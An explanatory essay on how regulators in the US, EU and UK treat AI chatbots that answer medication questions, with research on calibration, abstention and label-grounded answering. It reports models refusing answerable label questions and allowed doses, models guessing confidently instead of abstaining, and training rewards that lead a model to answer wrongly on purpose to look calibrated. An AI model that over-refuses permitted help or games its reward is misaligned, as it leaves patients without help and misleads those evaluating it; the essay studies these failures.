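General-purpose products mostly aren't regulated as medical devices because their makers don't present them as medical. Google presents its product as a search engine, and OpenAI said when it announced ChatGPT Health that the product wasn't for diagnosis or treatment. In January 2026, Makary said that the FDA didn't intend to regulate software that simply provides information, and gave ChatGPT and Google as examples.

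This gives companies an awkward incentive. A company that builds a dosing app for patients, tests it and advertises it truthfully has to deal with the FDA, but another can let a general chatbot answer the same dosing questions, with less testing for that purpose, and avoid the FDA by disclaiming medical use. The chatbot may also reach far more people.

*Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, published by Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center for health law, argues that a disclaimer isn't enough to keep a health chatbot from legally being a medical device. To determine a product's intended use, the FDA can consider any relevant source, including advertising, the product's design, and whether the maker knows how customers use it. OpenAI knows that people ask ChatGPT about their health. The article argues that offering a health product without guardrails against diagnosis is a design choice,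 and therefore evidence of intent.

The argument is stronger for a chatbot that reads someone's medical records than for a search summary. A company that connects lab results and medication lists to a model should expect people to ask about their own doses. The same reasoning might cover too much if applied to search, since Google has known for decades that people look up doses, and few would call a page of links a medical device. OpenAI has also brought connected records into ordinary chats since it launched ChatGPT Health, the article's example. This makes it harder to separate a medical product from a general one, although American law allows regulators to assess individual functions of a product.

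The article goes further and says the FDA should be obligated to act. That would be difficult to enforce because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), a case about the FDA itself, that courts generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. So even if the legal argument is correct, the practical result depends on whether the FDA chooses to act.

If the argument did prevail, it would favor withholding. It relies partly on a missing guardrail as evidence of intent, so a company could more easily claim that its chatbot falls outside the rules if the chatbot reliably declined to choose doses. Companies could then withhold useful answers along with dangerous ones to avoid regulation.

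### The FDA's discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate devices that use generative AI. The agency says on its website that its paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy changes and doesn't address whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

The paper classifies software on two axes. The first is what the software does. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists four positions on this axis: giving information without directing anyone, giving information that directs an action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting on its own. The second axis is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

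Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that, among the discussion paper's examples, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries a low risk, while advising someone how to adjust their long-acting insulin carries a high one, even though the software only provides information. The high-risk example is hard to reconcile with Makary's remark in January, in which he treated providing information as a reason not to regulate software.

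The grid captures part of the earlier calculation. Its consequences axis is close to L, the loss from a wrong answer, but neither axis measures u, the value of whatever the person would do without the answer. A dosing tool would therefore not rate any better for serving people who can't reach a pharmacist. The comparators don't account for u either. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes the paper as suggesting a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". Someone who would otherwise guess a dose might benefit from software that is worse than either.

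The paper treats advice to patients as potentially riskier than advice to professionals, because patients may be unable to recognize a wrong output. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make an instruction less directive, so a chatbot that recommends a higher gabapentin dose could no longer use the common defense that a closing referral makes the recommendation mere information.

A conversation can also shift from information to direction. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes the FDA's concern about chats that become more directive as they continue. A person might first ask what gabapentin is for, then mention pain, and finally ask whether to take another capsule tonight. Testing only the first answer would not show how the software handles the dosing question.

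### Assessing software like a clinician

For devices that need review before sale, the paper considers a "competency-based" assessment, loosely modeled on how doctors qualify. Developers would first run large sets of test questions on the product as people will use it, since testing the underlying model alone wouldn't be enough. Innolitics lists ten elements of this testing, six of which are directly relevant to drug questions.

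| Element | What the FDA would test | How it could go wrong with a medicine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calculation | Doses based on weight or kidney function, unit conversions | Doubling a child's ibuprofen by mixing up two strengths |
| Clinical knowledge | Contraindications, interactions, special populations | Recommending enoxaparin despite a heparin allergy |
| Gathering information | Follow-up questions, jumping to conclusions | Approving a painkiller without asking when the last dose was |
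| Calibration and deferral | False confidence on contested or outdated information | Presenting an old dose limit as current |
| Staying within scope | Drift over long chats, manipulation, excessive refusal | Refusing to read out a basic fact from the label |
| Robustness | Repeated questions, changes in wording | Giving different limits for "ibuprofen" and "Motrin" |

Most of the tests described earlier covered only one or two of these. Counting excessive refusal as a failure matters especially for defaults, because otherwise a chatbot could pass every safety test by refusing every question.

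Developers would then have to confirm that the product works in clinical conditions. The options range from running it on past patients' questions to conducting a prospective study, which the FDA wouldn't always require. The intermediate options are conversations with actors playing patients, clinicians' reviews of its work on real cases, and "shadow deployment", where the software runs alongside real care without influencing it.

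In the Oxford trial, people using the models did much worse than the models alone, which is a reason to be careful about the cheaper options. Shadow deployment would not detect this drop in performance, because nobody acts on the software's output. Trained actors might reveal whether a chatbot asks about kidney disease, but they know their character's medical history, while a real patient may not know that she has the disease.

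The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices through FDA review, strongly supports this trade because it would save developers money and catch failures that nobody predicted. Lenz (2026) observes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the agency has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them.

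For medicines, much depends on how the monitoring works. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous dose once in 10,000 answers. A test of 1,000 questions before launch has about a 90% chance of missing the problem (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). If clinicians later review 1,000 random answers a week, each week's review has the same chance of missing it. Meanwhile, a service giving a million drug answers a week would produce about 100 dangerous ones. Reviewers could catch more of these by concentrating on high-risk questions and on users who later ask about overdose symptoms.

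### Replies from doctors, hospitals and companies

RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in *GenAI* that the FDA received more than 500 comments. The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents physicians, called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. The AMA has been more specific about mental health. In letters described by Healthcare Dive, it urged members of Congress to prohibit chatbots from diagnosing or treating mental health conditions, and to have the FDA review those that do so as devices. It also complained that current rules weren't designed for tools that can move from casual conversation to treatment advice in one interaction, a concern that applies equally to advice about medicines.

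*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare provider groups, worried about who will answer for mistakes, want technology companies to be responsible for the devices' safety and performance because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument is even stronger for consumer chatbots, where no doctor sees the answer. Yet OpenAI's consumer terms make users responsible for judging whether an answer is right, even though they are the least able to check a dose.

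In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports using the two axes to think about risk but objects to using them to decide how the FDA classifies a device. It wants worked examples and warns that sharp boundaries on the grid would encourage companies to design around them. It also opposes the word "competency", arguing that the FDA should test specific tasks and avoid suggesting that software has general, human-like ability. This objection makes sense for dosing, because a chatbot that can answer many questions about lamotrigine may still be bad at arithmetic.

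The federation disagrees most about patients, and urges the FDA not to assume that a tool is riskier because they use it. It contrasts software that prepares information for a future appointment with software that recommends changing a medicine immediately, and argues that risk should depend on whether there are adequate safeguards between the output and the decision. Many dosing questions still rank as high risk by that standard, because someone asking about a missed dose or whether to take another painkiller usually wants to act before seeing a health professional.

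Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. In the United States, states license doctors, so a federal assessment modeled on licensing could overlap with state licensing.

The replies may not affect policy soon. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says formal policy could take months or years, and notes that a 2019 FDA discussion paper on AI devices led to key guidance only years later. The firm also points out that the FDA's new paper doesn't settle which functions count as devices. Google's overviews and ordinary ChatGPT conversations could therefore remain outside the framework.

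### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent of the American exemption for software that lets professionals review the basis for its recommendations. In a 2017 case about hospital software, the EU's Court of Justice held under the previous law that software is a medical device if it uses patients' data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. On this reasoning, the clinician's gabapentin tool would be a medical device in the EU, though it could be exempt in the United States.

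In the EU, software that provides information for treatment decisions is generally in class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. A tool for dosing methotrexate could plausibly belong in class III. An independent certification body has to assess products in class IIa or higher before they are sold. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed changes that would put more software in lower classes.

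Intended purpose matters in Europe too, where it is defined largely by what the manufacturer states in its labels, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation. The Petrie-Flom argument would probably be harder to make there, because the American rules give more weight to evidence outside those statements. EU guidance also distinguishes software that helps individual patients from software that only provides literature or generic treatment pathways. An overview of gabapentin's usual dose looks generic, but a chatbot's answer based on the woman's blood test doesn't.

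The AI Act builds on these categories. AI systems that are medical devices needing independent assessment count as "high-risk", as do some others. Their makers must, among other things, manage risks, keep logs and enable human oversight. For medical devices, these duties were originally due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year. A chatbot with no medical purpose doesn't become high-risk just because someone asks it about a dose. General-purpose models have separate obligations, which don't include a test of dosing accuracy.

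Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, may be more relevant to search summaries. It requires the largest search engines, such as Google, to assess and reduce systemic risks, including harm to public health. The Commission can therefore ask about dangerous drug summaries without first deciding that they are medical devices. However, the law doesn't set an acceptable error rate or require Google to let users turn the summaries off.

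### The United Kingdom

Device rules in Great Britain still derive from the EU's older directives, while Northern Ireland follows the current EU regulation. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) usually treats software that calculates a dose as a medical device. Under its guidance, software may be exempt if it only provides information to professionals, who ultimately rely on their own knowledge. This is closer to the American approach than to the EU's. Much software falls into the lowest risk class under the older rules, so makers can declare for themselves that it meets the requirements.

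In a 2023 blog post, the MHRA wrote that a language model is unlikely to be a medical device if it is general-purpose and its developer makes no medical claims, but likely to be one if the developer adapts or directs it towards medical use. This would exempt most search summaries from device regulation. A chatbot feature that invites people to connect their health records is harder to classify, because a company could be directing a general model towards medicine while denying it.

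These rules may change. In September 2025, the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on regulating AI in healthcare. In October 2026, MHRA and FDA officials discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. The British ruling that gave publishers more control over Google's AI features came from the competition regulator and didn't concern medical safety.

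### Utah's supervised renewals

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot that lets AI from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions, on agreed terms. The pilot covered about 190 common drugs and excluded painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI could renew others in that class by itself.

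Renewing a prescription is easier than answering most of the drug questions people ask chatbots. A clinician has already chosen the medicine and dose, so the system mainly has to check whether anything has changed. It doesn't have to do something like design a schedule for stopping lamotrigine. It can also collect the facts it needs before renewing the prescription.

The initial review is useful for finding common faults, but 250 cases are too few to show that serious errors are rare. If doctors found no dangerous renewals among them, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (0.988²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). Later checks would matter more, especially for patients whose kidney function had declined since their last prescription. On the FDA's grid, the system starts as supervised action and ends as autonomous action, which puts it further along the first axis than any chatbot that only gives advice.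 Utah can't waive federal device law, though it can relax its own rules on who may prescribe.

### Which defaults the rules allow

None of these regimes directly decides whether people should be able to turn an AI answer off.

| Regime | Unavoidable answer | Optional answer | Withheld by default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current American rules | Permitted in practice for general-purpose products | Permitted on the same terms | Permitted, and the safest legal course for an unapproved tool that would choose patients' doses |
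| FDA discussion paper | Left open | Left open | Favors withholding risky answers but counts excessive refusal as a failure |
| EU | Permitted if the product has no medical purpose | Permitted on the same terms | Required in effect for higher-class devices until they are certified |
| UK | Permitted for general-purpose products without medical claims | Permitted on the same terms | Required in effect for devices that don't yet meet the rules |
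| Utah pilot | Not part of the pilot | Patients ask for a renewal | Applies to excluded drugs and to renewals that don't meet the conditions |

Letting users turn off AI answers wouldn't change a product's legal status in any of these jurisdictions. A dosing tool that is a device remains one if patients have to opt in. Likewise, a general search summary doesn't become a device because people can't avoid it. Device law applies according to what a product is for and how much harm it could do, and neither depends on whether the user asked for an AI answer.

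The rules affect defaults indirectly, through what companies can safely promise. A hospital portal that declines to give dosing advice avoids a difficult regulatory question, while a search engine can answer the same patient with little risk of being treated as a medical device maker. As a result, the patient may get a dose from the search engine, which lacks her kidney results, and only a referral from the portal that has them.

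## Tests of confidence, sourcing and abstention

A company that wanted to release only the drug answers that are likely enough to be right, instead of withholding a whole class, would need a reliable way to estimate how likely each answer is to be right. Researchers have tested several ways to do this, as well as whether models decline when they should and whether giving them the drug label helps. Some of these tests used medical questions and others used trivia or mathematics, so it is uncertain how well all the results apply to medicines.

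### Getting a confidence figure from a model

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it to end its answer with a percentage. This can be done with any chatbot, but the model generates the percentage the same way it generates the rest of its text, so the number may have little to do with how often it is right. In the potassium test described earlier, GPT-5-chat expressed high confidence in every answer but averaged 45% accuracy.

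Another method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If eight of ten replies give 5 mL as a child's ibuprofen dose, confidence in that dose is 80%. This takes more computing time, and it can't catch a mistake that a model makes every time. The chatbots in the Thai test, for example, repeated their wrong answers over two weeks.

Researchers can also use token probabilities to measure a model's confidence. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter "B" directly measures the model's confidence in that option. Confidence is harder to measure in free text, because a model may divide its probability between "5 mL" and "one teaspoon", which are the same dose. Companies also don't always release these probabilities.

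With any of these methods, a model that assumes healthy kidneys may still be confident in a dose that is wrong for the person asking.

### Scoring calibration

To score calibration, researchers group answers by confidence and check how many in each group were right. Here is a made-up example with 100 answers about doses.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Actual accuracy | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
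| 95% | 50 | 45 | 90% | 5 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group. Here it is 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 5.5 percentage points.

A useless confidence figure can get a perfect score on this measure. Suppose another model also gets 78 of the 100 answers right but always gives its confidence as 78%. Its calibration error is zero, yet its confidence doesn't help identify the 22 wrong answers. The Brier score helps with this problem by taking the difference between the confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), squaring it and averaging over all the answers, so lower is better. The model in the table scores 0.160 and the one that always gives 78% scores 0.172.

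A model can also be well calibrated overall but overconfident on questions where mistakes are dangerous. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence, of which 900 are label facts and 100 are doses for people with weak kidneys. If 94% of the label facts but only 54% of the doses are right, the model is still right exactly 90% of the time overall. A company would therefore need to check calibration separately for each class of drug question.

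### Trading coverage for accuracy

A system that withholds its least confident answers makes fewer mistakes but helps fewer people. A risk–coverage curve shows this trade-off by plotting the error rate among the answers given (the risk) against the share of questions answered (the coverage). The 100 answers above give three points on the curve.

| Lowest confidence at which the system answers | Coverage | Errors among answers given |
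| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 80% | 17.5% |
| 60% | 100% | 22% |

The curve depends only on how well confidence ranks the answers, so an overconfident model can still be useful if a company sets the cutoff from measured error rates instead of the stated percentages. But no cutoff in this example brings errors below 10%. If a dose has to be at least 95% likely to be right, the system should give none of these answers. The model that always gives 78% confidence can only answer everything or nothing, so it has no real curve.

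*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, April 2026) measured this trade-off on real models using PopQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with many obscure facts. In the I-CALM prompt, the researchers ask a model for its confidence and announce a payoff of 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". They also list principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." Whenever a model declined to answer, they made it give its best guess, which showed whether it had withheld a right answer.

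The table shows their results for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

| Method | Coverage | Errors among answers given | Right answers withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simply ask the question | 97% | 53.3% | 0.6% |
| Tell the model to say "I don't know" if unsure | 29% | 22.0% | 53.2% |
| Keep the answers with the highest stated confidence | 56.4% | 32.3% | 17.8% |
| I-CALM prompt | 56.4% | 35.5% | 19.2% |

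Telling the model it could say "I don't know" more than halved both its error rate and its number of right answers. An older Llama model given the same instruction answered only 0.2% of the questions. I-CALM did better than a simple confidence cutoff on the Llama model and slightly better on a Gemini model, but slightly worse on GPT-5 mini.

GPT-5 mini didn't follow the payoffs closely. If a model's confidence in an answer is c, answering earns c − (1 − c) points on average, which is more than the 0.4 points for abstaining only when c is above 0.7. A model whose confidence was accurate and that answered only above that threshold would be right on more than 70% of the questions it answered, but GPT-5 mini was right on 64.5%.

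The researchers also tried a penalty of 100 points for a wrong answer, in a version of the prompt without the principles. With that penalty, the model should have answered only when it was more than 99% sure. The error rate among its answers hardly changed: it was 42.5%, compared with 41.8% for a one-point penalty. A reward of 40 points for "I don't know" had more effect, lowering the error rate to 28.5%, although with a reward that high the model should never have answered. So a company can't assume that a chatbot will become careful enough because its instructions describe a dosing error as a disaster. It would be safer to apply the cutoff in separate software and measure the result.

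### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's confidence into a list of possible answers, with a guarantee about how often the list includes the right one. For multiple-choice questions, a target of 90% means the list should include the right answer at least 90% of the time.

1. Collect questions with known answers, such as 99 questions about doses. These are the calibration set.
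2. Score each question as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. A high score means that the right answer surprised the model.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cutoff. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new question, keep every option whose score is no higher than the cutoff. Here, that means every option with a probability of at least 0.15.
5. Answer if one option remains. If several remain, ask for more information or refer the person to someone else.

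Suppose a parent asks how many millilitres of ibuprofen contain 100 mg. The model assigns a probability of 0.55 to 5 mL, 0.30 to 2.5 mL, 0.10 to 10 mL and 0.05 to 1.25 mL. The list then contains 5 mL and 2.5 mL. Of the American products described earlier, the first answer is right for the children's liquid and the second for the infant drops, so the system should ask which one the parent has.

The guarantee is that, on average, at least 90% of the lists will include the right answer if the new questions come from the same source as the calibration set. The system can still be right less than 90% of the time when it gives a single answer. For example, it might list one option for 600 of 1,000 questions and several for the other 400. If all 400 longer lists include the right answer, 100 of the 600 single answers (17%) could be wrong and the guarantee would still hold.

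The guarantee also does not apply to each group of patients separately. The lists could include the right answer for 92% of 950 healthy adults but only 52% of 50 people with weak kidneys, which still averages 90%. A separate calibration set for each group would fix this, but only if the system knows which group a person belongs to.

The guarantee no longer holds when users' questions stop resembling the calibration set. This could happen if a company calibrates on exam questions and then answers hurried searches from parents, or if a drug label changes and the answer key goes out of date. An updated model also needs to be recalibrated. Free-text answers are also difficult because they have no fixed list of options.

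A 90% target would also be far too low for many doses. For a target of 99.9%, the method needs at least 999 calibration questions before it can rule out any option, and experts would have to check the answers for each class of question.

### Do models decline medical questions?

The most direct medical test is MedAbstain, from *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, January 2026). The researchers took about 2,000 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which is based on medical licensing exams, and AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions. They used GPT-4.1-mini to remove the most important fact from each question, then tested models on the complete and incomplete versions, with and without an option to abstain. They also used conformal prediction with a 90% target, calibrating on 30% of the questions and testing on the rest.

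None of the four GPT models abstained on any of the AMBOSS questions, even when the key fact was missing. In one setting, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 82.4% on complete questions to 67.4% on incomplete ones. Adding the option to abstain didn't improve its accuracy, which was then 65.4%.

Some open models abstained too often. In one setting, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 65.9% of the incomplete questions and 56.4% of the complete ones, so its abstentions were a poor sign that information was missing. The option to abstain also cut its accuracy on the complete questions from 45.9% to 24.9%.

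Human reviewers checked a small sample of results from Qwen models. They thought abstaining was appropriate for 38 of 49 incomplete questions, but the models abstained on only five of those 38. The models also abstained on two questions where the reviewers thought an answer was reasonable.

The prompts may explain some of this reluctance, because they told the models to select the only correct option. A model might do better if a company told it to look for missing facts. The newer models in DoseBench, the painkiller test, usually recognized missing information when "impossible to judge" was one of the expected answers.

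A German study, *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, July 2026), allows a comparison between models and physicians, but on grading answers rather than giving them. Ten physicians and nine models graded language models' answers to 3,800 medical questions, with five answers per question. Graders could mark an answer correct or incorrect, or abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge it.

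The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine models abstained on at most 0.51% of answers overall. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini never abstained in 19,000 judgments each.

This doesn't prove that the models should have abstained more. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the physicians' consensus on 87.8% of answers in a core set of questions, close to the 88.3% for an individual physician compared with the other nine. All the graders could see a reference answer, which someone at home wouldn't have. More worryingly, most of the models almost never abstained, and did so hardly any more often on hard questions than on easy ones. Their users therefore rarely got the useful warning that a pharmacist can give by saying "I'm not sure."

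### How scoring and training encourage guessing

One likely reason is that most popular tests give no credit for "I don't know", so even a wild guess scores better on average. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* made this argument in September 2025, and a revised version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

The revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, the set of factual questions that Oumi used to test Google's overviews. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini declined more often and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy because some of its guesses were right. A developer who chose between them by accuracy alone would pick o4-mini, even though it would mislead more people.

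The researchers then tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether the two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. This reduced errors in all four models but also discarded some right answers, so their accuracy scores fell. The researchers still recommend stating in the question how errors will be penalized, but the I-CALM results suggest that models may not adjust enough to the penalty.

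Better scoring wouldn't remove every cause of error. The same researchers show that, under simplified assumptions, a newly trained model's error rate on arbitrary facts is at least about the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text. A warning about a rarely used drug may appear only once, while basic facts about ibuprofen appear many times.

Developers can also train a model to state its confidence accurately, but a badly chosen reward teaches it to give up. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, July 2026) compared rewards based on the Brier score. One family of rewards gives 1 − k(1 − c)² for a right answer and −kc² for a wrong one, where c is the model's stated confidence and k sets how much calibration matters compared with being right.

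When a model has a true chance p of being right, its best honest attempt is to state p as its confidence, which earns an average reward of p − kp(1 − p). A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0. If p is 0.3 and k = 1, the honest attempt earns 0.09, so it is worth making. With k = 2 it earns −0.12, so the model does better by answering wrongly on purpose, and its confidence will look perfectly calibrated.

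This happened when the researchers trained a small Qwen model on questions about supplied texts, some of which were missing. On the hardest questions, the model got 21.0% right when trained only to be correct, 20.3% with k = 1 and 9.6% with k = 2. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, k = 2 reduced its accuracy to almost zero. Some models trained with rewards of this kind learned to reply "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

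Training only for correctness made the models most overconfident, while k = 1 generally produced better calibration with similar accuracy. These were small models, and neither this study nor I-CALM tested medical questions. Still, a company that advertises a well-calibrated drug chatbot should also report how many answerable questions it gets right, because a chatbot that doesn't try to answer hard questions can have excellent calibration.

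### Ways to abstain without leaving someone stranded

"I can't help with that" is usually the least useful way to abstain. Suppose a parent writes, "My two-year-old has a fever and has been throwing up all day. How much ibuprofen can I give her?" The American label for the children's liquid lists 5 mL for a child of two or three who weighs 24 to 35 pounds. It also carries a warning to ask a doctor first if the child has lost a lot of fluid from vomiting. An answer of "5 mL" would match the dosing table but omit the most important warning.

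There are at least four better options than either that answer or a flat refusal.

| Form of abstention | What the parent reads | What could still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask for a missing fact | Questions about which product she has, the child's weight, earlier doses and whether the child is keeping fluids down | The parent guesses the weight or leaves without replying |
| Quote the label without personalizing it | The dosing table for each product and the warning about vomiting | The parent reads the row for the wrong product |
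| Answer only the safe part | Advice to talk to a doctor before giving ibuprofen, and the signs of dehydration, but no dose | The parent uses a dose she remembers from last year |
| Refer | How to reach a pharmacist, doctor or nurse, or a poison centre if the child has already had too much | Nobody answers at 2 a.m. |

A chatbot can combine these responses. It could immediately give the warning about vomiting, then ask whether the child is drinking. If the parent can't reach a doctor, it could explain when the child needs urgent care. A search summary can't ask questions first, so it would have to quote the label, give the safe part of the answer or refer the parent to a professional.

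The parent's reply can also change the kind of question the system has to answer. If she writes that she gave 5 mL of the infant drops an hour ago, the child has had 200 mg, twice the dose on the label. Instead of calculating the next dose, the system should tell her not to give more for now and to call a poison centre, where staff can work out from the child's weight whether the child needs care.

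How researchers count these replies affects a system's score. All four would fail a test that accepts only a number, while a bare refusal would get full marks if any form of caution counted. Graders should instead check whether the reply gives the parent a safe next step.

### Giving the model the drug label

Even a system that quotes the label can go wrong, because it has to find the right passage and read it correctly. *LABEL* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) still gives a good reason to use labels. It measured how often Wikipedia articles and research abstracts mention what a drug treats and who must avoid it. Across 574 drugs, 29.0% of the sampled conditions that a drug treats appeared in at least one of these two sources, compared with only 15.9% of those that make it dangerous. The official labels covered both kinds of condition about equally.

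The researchers found a similar imbalance in what models know. From the smallest to the largest of five Qwen models, accuracy rose by 18.3 percentage points on what drugs treat but by only 5.0 on who must avoid those drugs. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so leading models probably know many more of these warnings.

When a drug's label named the condition, giving small models the label raised their accuracy from 40.0% to 55.8% on questions about who must avoid the drug. When the label didn't name the condition, accuracy fell slightly. A label may warn about "liver disease" without naming cirrhosis, so a system that searches only for the patient's exact words could miss a warning that applies.

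*FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models on 700 American drug labels. The research team came from two universities and the FDA. A model wrote most of the 17,223 questions, and FDA reviewers helped set the standards for choosing them. Some questions could be answered from one section of a label, while others required two. A further 3,935 asked about something the label didn't mention, so the right response was to decline.

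Here are the results for GPT-5.2.

| What the model received | Questions about one section | Questions about two sections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No label | 29.2% right | 45.2% right |
| The whole label | 54.1% right | 41.7% right |
| Only the passages it needed | 81.7% right | 80.6% right |

The model did far better with just the needed passages than with the whole label, so finding the right passages matters a lot. On questions about two sections, it did slightly worse with the whole label than with no document, possibly because it declined to answer more often when it had a document to check. Even with exactly the right passages, it got almost one in five questions wrong.

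Search software doesn't fully solve this. The labels averaged about 46 passages each. For questions about one section, the best search method found 58% of the needed passages in its first result and 81% in its first ten results. A system that relied on this method would sometimes have to answer without the needed passage.

The models' citations only moderately matched the passages each question was based on, with a best score of 0.53 out of 1. The scores probably understate how good their sourcing was, because labels often repeat a fact in a summary at the top, and a model may have cited a different copy from the one used for the question. The scores are still a reason not to treat a link to an official label as proof that a dose is right. Links in search summaries also often fail to support the text beside them.

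These questions suit regulators more than patients. One example is how taking the painkiller Zorvolex with food changes its absorption. A patient would be more likely to ask whether to take it before breakfast. The results are good evidence about reading labels, but a test of answers for the public would need everyday questions and incomplete facts.

### When models refuse too much

The most advanced models in FDARxBench declined about 99% of the unanswerable questions, but they also refused too many questions whose answers were in the label. On a combined measure of declining correctly, a much smaller Llama model had the best score, 0.80, compared with 0.70 for GPT-5.2, so a model that is better at answering isn't necessarily better at deciding when to answer.

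The unanswerable questions may also have been unusually easy to spot. The researchers made them by inserting a medical term that appeared nowhere in the label, so a model could succeed by checking for the word. A real patient might ask about a "water pill" when the label uses the word "diuretic", and a system that declined whenever a word was missing would refuse a valid question.

DoseBench found the same problem with painkillers. GPT-5.6-terra approved only about half of the allowed doses. If a model refuses an allowed dose of acetaminophen, a feverish patient could go without relief or take a drug that is riskier for them.

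*Improving LLM Reliability Through Hybrid Abstention and Adaptive Detection* (Sharma, Tapas and Patra, 2026) describes how lists of forbidden words can block harmless medical questions because they apply the same rules in every context. A filter for "overdose", for example, might stop a parent from learning the warning signs. The paper proposes stricter limits for medicine than for creative writing, and looser limits for users with a trustworthy record. Those looser limits would be a mistake for drug questions, because someone who has chatted politely for a year needs just as much protection as a new user when she asks about stopping an epilepsy drug.

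### Testing a default in four stages

No single test can show which default is best. A company could start with cheap tests that put nobody at risk, then move to tests with real users. The table lists what each stage would measure and which results would be evidence against each default.

| Stage | What it measures | Against an unavoidable answer | Against an optional answer | Against withholding by default |
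| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label-based questions | Errors weighted by severity, and needless abstentions | Some classes do more harm than good | A single setting turns on harmful classes along with useful ones | The withheld answers would do more good than harm |
| Repeated live audits | What people see on the real product | Dangerous errors appear, or return after an update | Answers come back for people who turned them off | Rewording gets past the filter, or the filter blocks simple label facts |
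| Randomized comparison | The doses and actions people choose | People make more harmful choices than those shown no AI answer | People at high risk keep a setting that leads to worse choices | People make more harmful choices than those shown an answer |
| Incident monitoring | Injuries and near misses after an answer or a refusal | Injuries among people who never asked for AI | Injuries among people who didn't know about the setting | Injuries among people who guessed after a refusal |

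For the label-based stage, pharmacists would write questions in all six classes, some with a key fact missing. They would set the penalty for each kind of mistake before seeing any answers. Suppose the penalty is 3 points for a minor error, 99 for a severe error and 1 for a needless abstention. As in the I-CALM study, an abstention is needless if the model's best guess is right when it is forced to give one. Here is a made-up comparison of three policies for the same model on 1,000 answerable questions.

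| Policy | Minor errors | Severe errors | Needless abstentions | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer everything | 25 | 5 | 0 | 570 |
| Answer the 800 most confident | 10 | 1 | 181 | 310 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | 970 | 970 |

Refusing everything does worst because this test, like the assessment in the FDA's discussion paper, counts excessive refusal as a failure. But the ranking depends on the penalties. If a severe error lost 1,000 points, refusing everything would score best of the three, so the company should publish its penalties and show how changing them affects the result. Questions with missing facts need separate scoring, because an abstention shouldn't count as needless just because a lucky guess about someone's kidneys would have led to the right answer.

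Live audits would then check whether the product behaves like the model in the test. Auditors should repeat them after every major model update and whenever an important drug label changes. They should keep some questions secret so that the company can't fix only the answers it knows will be checked. For optional answers, auditors would also turn the setting off and check over several weeks that it stays off. For a withheld class of answers, they would try misspellings, brand names and follow-up questions to see whether the product still answers.

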